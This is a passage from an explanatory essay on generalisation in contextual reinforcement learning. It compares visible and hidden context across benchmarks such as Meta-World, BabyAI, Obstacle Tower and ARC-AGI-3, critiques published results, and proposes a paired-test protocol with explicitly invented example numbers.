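| Pendulum | 0.47 / −0.48 | 1.01 / −0.03 |
| Mountain car | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.32 / −0.12 |
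| Ant | 0.93 / 0.95 | 1.04 / 1.06 |

The joint encoder was better in three environments, but even there it only slightly beat an agent that had trained without variation. Outside the training range in Pendulum, it did no better than random. Some of the rods in that test were ten times the default length, which reduces the motor's effect to a hundredth, so the task may have been impossible. In the mountain car, the joint encoder did much better in training but worse in the test.

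One possible reason is that during training the encoder receives random transitions from any earlier episode in the same context, whereas in the test it has only the current episode, which begins with no transitions. Training also requires a record of which transitions share a context, so the context isn't hidden from the learning algorithm.

To check whether the encoders had captured the context, Ndir and colleagues tried to predict it from the encoders' output. In Ant, the mean squared error was 1,108 for the joint encoder and 1,222 for the separate one. Always guessing the average of the eleven test masses would give a lower error than either, about 991, although the paper presents the joint encoder's result as an improvement. By this measure, neither encoder's output contained usable information about the mass. The joint encoder may have captured something else useful for walking, or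 its advantage may have nothing to do with inferring the context.

### Knowing the context and knowing enough to act

An encoder can therefore succeed or fail in two different ways, and *Observations Meet Actions* gives each a definition. Let $C$ be the context, $O$ the first $k$ steps of the episode and $Z$ the encoder's summary of them. The encoder is observation sufficient if

$$I(C; Z) = I(C; O),$$

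where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The summary then contains everything that the $k$ steps reveal about the context. The encoder is control sufficient if some policy that receives $Z$ earns as much on average as the best policy that receives $C$. A stronger version requires the value of every action to be the same under $Z$ as under the true context.

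An encoder can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two actions, and the right action for the context earns 1 while the wrong one loses 1. The agent sees a signal that indicates the correct context 80% of the time, then acts once. The best policy earns only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for an agent that knows the context. An encoder that passes on the signal loses no information, so the gap is due to the weak evidence. By the same standard, no encoder is control sufficient in the ten-step XOR example, where the first choice is always a guess.

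The strong version of control sufficiency does not in general imply observation sufficiency, although *Observations Meet Actions* also claims that it does. Suppose the door by the post room leads to the east corridor in one building and to the west corridor in another, and the corridors are equally long. The robot sees which corridor it is in, so its observations identify the building. An encoder that discards this information is not observation sufficient, but the robot loses no reward because every action has the same value in both buildings. The paper's proof doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that contexts with different transitions always have different optimal values. The two properties are therefore separate, so measuring how well an encoder identifies the context can't replace measuring the return.

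The method built on these definitions, BCPO, trains an encoder to give similar summaries to episodes from the same context and different summaries to episodes from different ones. A penalty for storing information grows during training, so the encoder gradually discards details. The policy is again SAC. The experiments varied the mass of simulated bodies (and also pole length in CartPole) between 0.75 and 2 times the default in training and between 0.5 and 2.5 times in the test. These are average test returns over five runs:

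| Task | Context hidden, no history | Last ten steps appended to the input | BCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 384 | 419 | 365 |
| Hopper | 1,266 | 1,477 | 1,234 |
| Walker | 1,716 | 1,742 | 1,652 |
| Cheetah | 2,450 | 2,178 | 3,129 |
| Ant | 1,685 | 102 | 1,965 |
| Humanoid | 2,018 | 698 | 2,106 |

In the paper's results, BCPO is best in three of the six tasks, not the five stated in the text. In the other three, an agent with no information about the context did slightly better than BCPO. BCPO's advantage in Humanoid is small compared with the variation between runs. Appending the raw history worked well for simple bodies but failed for Ant and Humanoid, where ten steps of history make a very large input. An encoder seems to be worth adding mainly when the body is complex. PEARL, an older method that infers the context, scored below BCPO in all six tasks.

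A seventh competitor, which predicts the physical parameters and passes the prediction to the policy, failed almost completely, with a return of 10 in CartPole. *Observations Meet Actions* attributes this method to Kumar and colleagues, but their method, RMA, estimates the compressed vector $z$ and outperformed parameter prediction. The failure is therefore not evidence against RMA. The comparison has no agent that receives the true context, so it doesn't show how much of the achievable return BCPO recovers.

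### Tasks with hidden rules

In these experiments the hidden context is a number, or a chemistry drawn from a known set. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from DeepMind's Adaptive Agent project, went further by training an agent with memory in a large family of 3D tasks. Each task can have several "production rules", which govern how objects change when the agent brings them together. These rules are the context, and the designers can show each one to the agent, hide parts of it or hide it entirely, without otherwise changing the task.

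The agents that researchers now ask to work out unstated rules are mostly language models. The best-known test is the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what its actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, including those spent working out the rules and the goal.

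One can treat the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game as its hidden context, although neither the organisers nor the model developers describe ARC-AGI-3 as a CMDP. The games do not come from a stated distribution, and the models have no defined set of training contexts, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the organisers' latest results with full details. On non-public games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. In a run with the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

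In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with the second setup. Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because competition entries run under strict limits on computing power (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

Memory made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned before each move. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

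OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup at the time deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Under the standard setup, the model could still see a record of its recent moves, so it had much of the evidence, but it had to work out its conclusions again before each move. The higher score reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

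The agent software around a model can matter as much. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% is for the public games and the two figures may not be directly comparable.

GPT-6 Astra follows the same cycle of acting, observing and updating, and its estimate of the context is unusually easy to inspect. Its notes record objects, rules and plans in shorthand, whereas RMA's estimate is eight unlabelled numbers. In a separate test that let the model run code, it wrote programs that simulated each game, and in one game it wrote a script to check its predictions against what it observed.

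Inference in the ARC-AGI-3 games is easier in one respect than working out whether a floor is wet. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, so a single move can rule out a hypothesis for good, whereas a robot whose wheel slips once is only 87.5% sure that the floor is wet. ARC-AGI-3 has no ideal observer to compare agents with, as Alchemy does, so a model that beats the median human may still use more actions than it needs.

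## Does a test of generalisation need both visible and hidden context?

Kirk and colleagues recommend that future environments use seed-based generation for variety, but also let researchers control features finely enough to study one kind of generalisation at a time. Benjamins and colleagues put more emphasis on control and mostly avoided random generation in CARL.

This advice covers what the researcher controls but not what the agent sees. A benchmark can follow it while showing the agent everything, as in a maze game with an adjustable size that always displays the whole maze. It can also follow it while hiding important features, as in generated buildings with adjustable friction that the robot is never given. Researchers can also compare visible and hidden context using only seeds, as with Procgen's Maze and its restricted-view variant. The claim that a test needs both visible and hidden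 context therefore needs a separate argument.

### The argument for both

The argument for including both starts from deployment, where agents usually observe some of the context but not all of it. A self-driving car receives its destination but not the slipperiness of the road, and a robot moved from simulation to the real world loses access to the friction coefficient. Kirk and colleagues also give a healthcare example, in which each patient is a context. A treatment policy may receive the patient's medical history, but that may not show how strongly the patient will react to a drug.

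A test in which all context is visible doesn't require the agent to infer any of it, so it gives no evidence about whether the agent can work out a feature it isn't given. A delivery robot that always receives the friction coefficient can score perfectly while ignoring every skid, then fail on a floor whose friction it isn't told. Such a test can still be hard, since an agent can see a new zoo's map and not know how to read it.

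The last premise is that a low score when the context is hidden doesn't show where the agent failed, or whether any agent could have done better. In Alchemy, researchers could locate the failure only by giving the agent the hidden chemistry and measuring how much it improved.

These premises support two designs. A mixed test shows the agent some features and hides others in the same episode, as happens in deployment. A paired test uses the same feature twice, once shown and once hidden, to find out why an agent fails. A mixed test can't replace a paired one, because its score doesn't separate the possible causes of a failure. If a car doesn't reach the right town, it may have misread the destination it was shown, misjudged ice it wasn't told about, or both.

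### BabyAI, MiniHack and Obstacle Tower

BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a test with both visible and hidden context, in which an agent carries out written instructions in a grid world. Each mission combines an instruction with a generated starting layout. At every step the agent receives the instruction as text and a view of the 7×7 cells in front of it. The instruction is therefore visible context, while much of the layout stays hidden until the agent explores. Some instructions also leave out necessary steps, such as finding a key of the right colour before opening a door.

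The benchmark has 19 levels of difficulty, and four of them nearly separate reading from searching:

| | One object, so the agent can ignore the instruction | Several objects, so the agent has to read it |
|---|---|---|
| One room | GoToObj | GoToLocal |
| Nine connected rooms | GoToObjMaze | GoTo |

An agent that does well in GoToLocal but badly in GoToObjMaze probably has trouble with the hidden layout rather than the language. However, the nine rooms in GoToObjMaze also mean longer routes and more doors, which could also explain the difference.

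*Minari* (2026), a collection of recorded episodes for training agents, comes closer to a paired test. It includes every BabyAI level in two versions, one with the usual partial view and one with the full grid, making 170 datasets of 1,000 episodes each. All the episodes come from a programmed bot that solves every level. In its original design, the bot tracks the cells it has seen and explores to find the rest. If the bot behind the new recordings still does so, an agent that imitates it with the full grid will learn to search for objects it can already see, and the benefit of seeing the full grid will look smaller than it is.

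MiniHack gives researchers more choice. An example in *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) creates two rivers, randomly fills them with lava, water or ice, adds two random monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. A researcher could always use ice and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers can also choose between a view of the whole grid, a view centred on the agent, or both. Even the whole-grid view may not show the full layout, because NetHack reveals its map only as the player explores.

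These options allow a paired test with generated layouts, but users have to set it up. In their experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues trained and tested agents on the full distribution of levels. For studies of generalisation, they recommend training on a limited set of seeds and testing on held-out seeds or the full distribution. They also advise researchers to use the same observations when comparing methods and to disclose any additional information an agent received.

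Obstacle Tower, a 3D game in which the agent climbs from floor to floor, combines generated floor plans with visual themes that the researcher can select. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacle Tower*, tested fifteen people and several agents in three conditions. The table shows the average number of floors completed:

| | Fixed tower | New seeds | New seeds and a new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
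| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow (a relative of DQN), trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The agent can see the theme, which changes how a door looks but not what the agent should do with it. Yet when the theme changed, the better of the two agents with varied training lost most of its remaining score. An experimenter who hid features but never changed visible ones would have missed this weakness.

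The results are less informative about the hidden floor plan. Agents trained on 100 towers got stuck at about the fifth floor, where locked doors first appear. Juliani and colleagues suggest that the agents had no long-term memory and couldn't remember which doors they had found locked. They didn't test an agent with long-term memory, so this remains a guess. They planned a later version of the game that could give the agent the current floor plan, which would allow a paired test.

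### What agents see in Meta-World

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has separate modes for visible and hidden context. It introduces 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a goal. The context is the task and the positions of the object and the goal. The agent receives 39 numbers, three of which are the goal's coordinates. Modes that hide the goal set these three to zero, so the input always has the same length.

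In the multi-task (MT) modes, the agent practises a set of tasks and the researcher tests it on the same set. In the meta-learning (ML) modes, it has to adapt to something new within a few attempts. Combining the original paper with the later account by McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, gives the following picture:

| Mode | Does the agent receive the task? | Does it receive the goal position? | What is new in the test? |
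|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | There is only one | Yes | Nothing |
| MT10, MT50 | Usually, as a code | Yes | Nothing |
| ML1 | There is only one | No | Positions |
| ML10, ML45 | No | No | Tasks and positions |

The code is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current task.

The difference between an MT score and an ML score doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the context, because the modes also differ in other ways. Only the ML test contains new tasks. In the ML modes, the agent also gets several practice episodes before scoring begins (ten in the experiments of McLean and colleagues), so the result isn't zero-shot.

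In the original results, the best multi-task method solved 68.3% of MT10, where it was told which task it faced. In ML10, RL², an agent whose memory carries over between episodes of the same task, was told neither the task nor the goal. It solved 86.9% of its training tasks and 35.8% of the new ones. These results don't show that hiding the context helps in training, because the algorithms and the sets of tasks also differed.

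The same software allows a better comparison. The *Basic Usage* page by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Meta-World, describes two versions of each task, GoalObservable and GoalHidden. The only difference is that GoalHidden sets the goal's coordinates to zero in the observation. Training the same algorithm on both versions, with the same training and test positions, gives a paired test.

An agent may still be able to infer a feature that has been replaced with zeros in its input. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent that receives images might identify the task from them and memorise the training tasks instead of learning to adapt. Even without images, an object's position can reveal the task if, for example, the door is always in the same place. This is one reason they vary the positions.

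### Do the instructions match the benchmark?

The documentation is somewhat unclear about what an agent sees. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, policies in MT10 and MT50 should receive the one-hot vector that identifies the task. The basic usage page leaves this to the user ("We don't enforce how users utilize task one-hot vectors"). Two researchers can therefore both report MT10 scores even if only one gave the agent this vector.

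Other details conflict too. The Farama Foundation's *State Space* page describes an observation of 9 numbers instead of 39. One page lists three test tasks for ML10 and another lists five. MT10 is described as having fixed object and goal positions, but McLean and colleagues describe random positions and test each task once at each of 50 goal locations. "Fixed" probably means that the 50 locations stay the same throughout, but a reader could easily take it to mean a single location.

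Users also change which parts of the context are visible. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) masked the goal positions to force its agents to adapt during the test. This is a sensible choice, and the paper says so openly. Otherwise, a reader comparing its scores with those of an agent that sees the goal would have mistaken a difference in information for a difference in ability.

The most damaging change came after the original publication, when the developers replaced all the reward functions. Some users noticed, and *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains that its baseline scores differ from the original ones for this reason. But the developers did not label the two sets of rewards as separate versions of the benchmark, and later papers compared scores from both.

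McLean and colleagues showed that the change in rewards explained the apparent advance of a method called MOORE over an older one, Soft Modularization, on MT10. An earlier paper had reported 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, but MOORE's score came from the new rewards and Soft Modularization's from the old ones. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with the new rewards, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%.

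Changing the rewards can also change what the agent sees. RL² takes its past rewards as input, and when the goal is hidden, they are important evidence of where it is. In one task, the old reward for success was about 1,200 per step and the new one is 10. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, and McLean and colleagues suspect that such large raw inputs made learning difficult.

McLean and colleagues also mention that earlier papers distinguish a "fixed" and a "conditioned" version of Meta-World. The current version does not make this distinction, though they say earlier versions may have. They now let users explicitly select either set of rewards, and they advise researchers to rerun older methods instead of copying published scores.

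### A protocol for the delivery robot

A paired test for the delivery robot could work as follows. All numbers in this example are invented.

A simulator generates each floor plan from a seed, while the researcher sets the friction of the floor and the weight of the parcel. The robot has a scale, so every agent receives the weight as well as the destination. In half of the training episodes, friction varies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the parcel weighs 5 kg. In the other half, the parcel weighs between 5 and 20 kg and friction is 0.8. The researcher trains three kinds of agent:

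- Specialists each train at a single friction and weight, in many different floor plans. There is one for each of the six settings in the test.
- The shown agent trains on the full training set, has memory and receives the friction coefficient.
- The inferring agent has the same network, memory and training set, but its friction input is always zero.

The test has three parts. The first uses four settings from training, the second a new combination (friction 0.4 with a 20 kg parcel) and the third a new value (friction 0.2 with a 5 kg parcel). Each agent makes 500 deliveries in each part. All of them use the same new floor plans, so a specialist has trained with the friction and weight of its test but not in its buildings. These are the percentages of parcels that arrive on time without a collision:

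| Test | Specialists | Shown agent | Inferring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained values | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| New combination | 90 | 78 | 80 |
| New value | 70 | 35 | 52 |

The specialists' scores indicate how hard each part is. They fall from 95 to 70 on the slippery floor even though those specialists trained on it, so the floor's difficulty can explain a drop of about 25 points without any failure to generalise. As with the optimality gap, a specialist that learned badly would make the floor look harder than it is.

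The specialists outscore the shown agent by 3, 12 and 35 points. Missing information about friction can't explain these gaps, because the shown agent receives the friction coefficient and each specialist only ever experiences one. The 3-point gap comes from learning one policy for many settings. The gap widens to 12 and 35 points because the shown agent hadn't practised in those settings, so the increases measure its failure to generalise.

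With trained values, the shown agent beats the inferring agent by 4 points. This gap includes the unavoidable loss from having to find out the friction and any loss from inferring it badly. To separate the two, the researcher could train another agent that receives the friction coefficient only after the first corridor, by which time a good policy could have worked it out. If that agent also scores 88, the delay explains the gap, but if it scores 92, the inferring agent should have inferred the friction better.

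With the new combination, the shown agent is 2 points behind. This is little evidence of a real difference, because the random outcomes of the deliveries alone give the difference a standard error of about 2.6 points, and variation between training runs adds to it. The 17-point deficit on the slippery floor is much too large to be explained by the random outcomes of the deliveries, but it could still come from variation between training runs, so the researcher should repeat the training several times before believing it.

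### Why the shown agent can score lower

Since the shown agent could have ignored the number, it must do worse because of what it learned. In training, the friction input was never below 0.4, so training didn't determine how the network should respond to 0.2. The inferring agent doesn't receive this number. It senses its wheels slipping, which also happened in training whenever it braked too hard, and it has learned to slow down in response. The shown agent had less reason to learn this, because it could usually use the number to judge how hard to brake before any wheel slipped.

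The researcher can check this explanation by telling the agent that is shown the friction that it is 0.4 when it is really 0.2. If the success rate rises from 35% to about 50%, the unfamiliar number was the main problem. If it stays at 35%, the agent probably never learned to respond to slipping.

In CARL, agents with context sometimes did worse than agents without it, which suggests that such reversals are a practical concern. In the invented example, a researcher who ran only the visible test would conclude that the method copes badly with slippery floors, although the version without the number copes much better. A researcher who ran only the hidden test would see a fall from 88% to 52% and might blame inference, but the specialists' scores suggest that more than two-thirds of the fall comes from the harder floor.

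### Objections

With five training runs per agent, the hidden test alone takes 5 runs, adding the shown agent brings the total to 10, and adding six specialists brings it to 40. Because the specialists account for 30 of those runs, a researcher with limited compute could keep the shown agent and train specialists only for the settings with surprising results. Smaller sets of tasks also reduce running time. McLean and colleagues report running times of about 6 hours for MT10 and 25 hours for MT50 on one graphics processor, and they added an intermediate set of 25 tasks for preliminary experiments.

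The shown agent is useful even if nobody deploys it, because it helps explain the other agent's score, much as the expert with access to the true physics did for the walking robot RMA. A real robot isn't told the floor's friction coefficient, so the shown agent's score doesn't predict how any real robot will perform. The score is misleading only if a paper presents it as evidence that the robot is ready for use.

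Some tasks become unsolvable when part of the context is hidden. If a researcher hides the destination, the robot can only try one door after another, and a low score doesn't measure its skill. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies between contexts, a policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every context. Meta-World can hide the goal because the agent gets several attempts and its rewards depend on its distance from the goal. A robot that gets one attempt and no rewards once deployed couldn't locate the goal this way. This is a good reason to hide only features that leave evidence in time for the agent to use it, unless agents will face the impossible version in practice. In that case, the fair comparison is with the best policy that has memory, and the researcher should expect a low score.

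Comparisons between shown and hidden context can be unfair because the agents have inputs of different sizes. Meta-World keeps the input the same length by filling the unused places with zeros. This equalises the size of the network but not the difficulty of learning, since a changing number is harder to handle than a constant zero. Each condition should therefore be tuned separately with the same budget, in line with Biedenkapp's warning about appended context. If one agent trains in both conditions, zero should also not be a possible value of the feature, because the agent couldn't distinguish "unknown" from "zero".

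The most serious objection is that a test should match the intended deployment. A hospital buying a delivery robot needs to know how often it will succeed in the hospital's own corridors, with the information it will have there. If the robot won't get friction readings in those corridors, a good score on a test that supplies them shouldn't count in its favour. If the hospital installs sensors that measure friction, the robot's ability to infer it matters only when the sensors fail. This objection has some support from Kirk and colleagues, whose first recommendation for evaluation is to use benchmarks for specific problems.

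The objection is right for an acceptance test of this kind, which needs both kinds of context only if the deployment has both. It is less convincing for research benchmarks, whose users have many deployments in mind and want to know which part of a method to improve. A method used only with visible context may fail for a user who can't supply that context, and developers can't tell what to fix from a single score obtained with hidden context. A research benchmark should therefore let users show or hide each important feature, even if no single study uses every combination.

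### What to report about visibility

Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to be explicit about which evaluation protocol they use, because small differences can favour one method over another. For visibility, a report on a benchmark result should state:

- for each feature that varies, whether the agent receives it as an input, can read it from a single observation, can infer it from the history of the episode, or has no access to it
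- whether any of this differs between training and testing, and whether the learning algorithm received features that the policy didn't
- who sets each feature, the researcher or the seed, and which values occur in training and in the test
- how the researcher hid a feature (by removing it, masking it or setting it to zero), and whether images, starting positions or other inputs could still reveal it
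- the units and scaling of visible features, and whether the input includes features that never change
- whether the agent has memory, whether it receives its rewards, and how many episodes it may use to adapt before scoring begins
- the version of the benchmark, including its reward functions
- the scores of any reference agents, such as specialists, and what information each of them had
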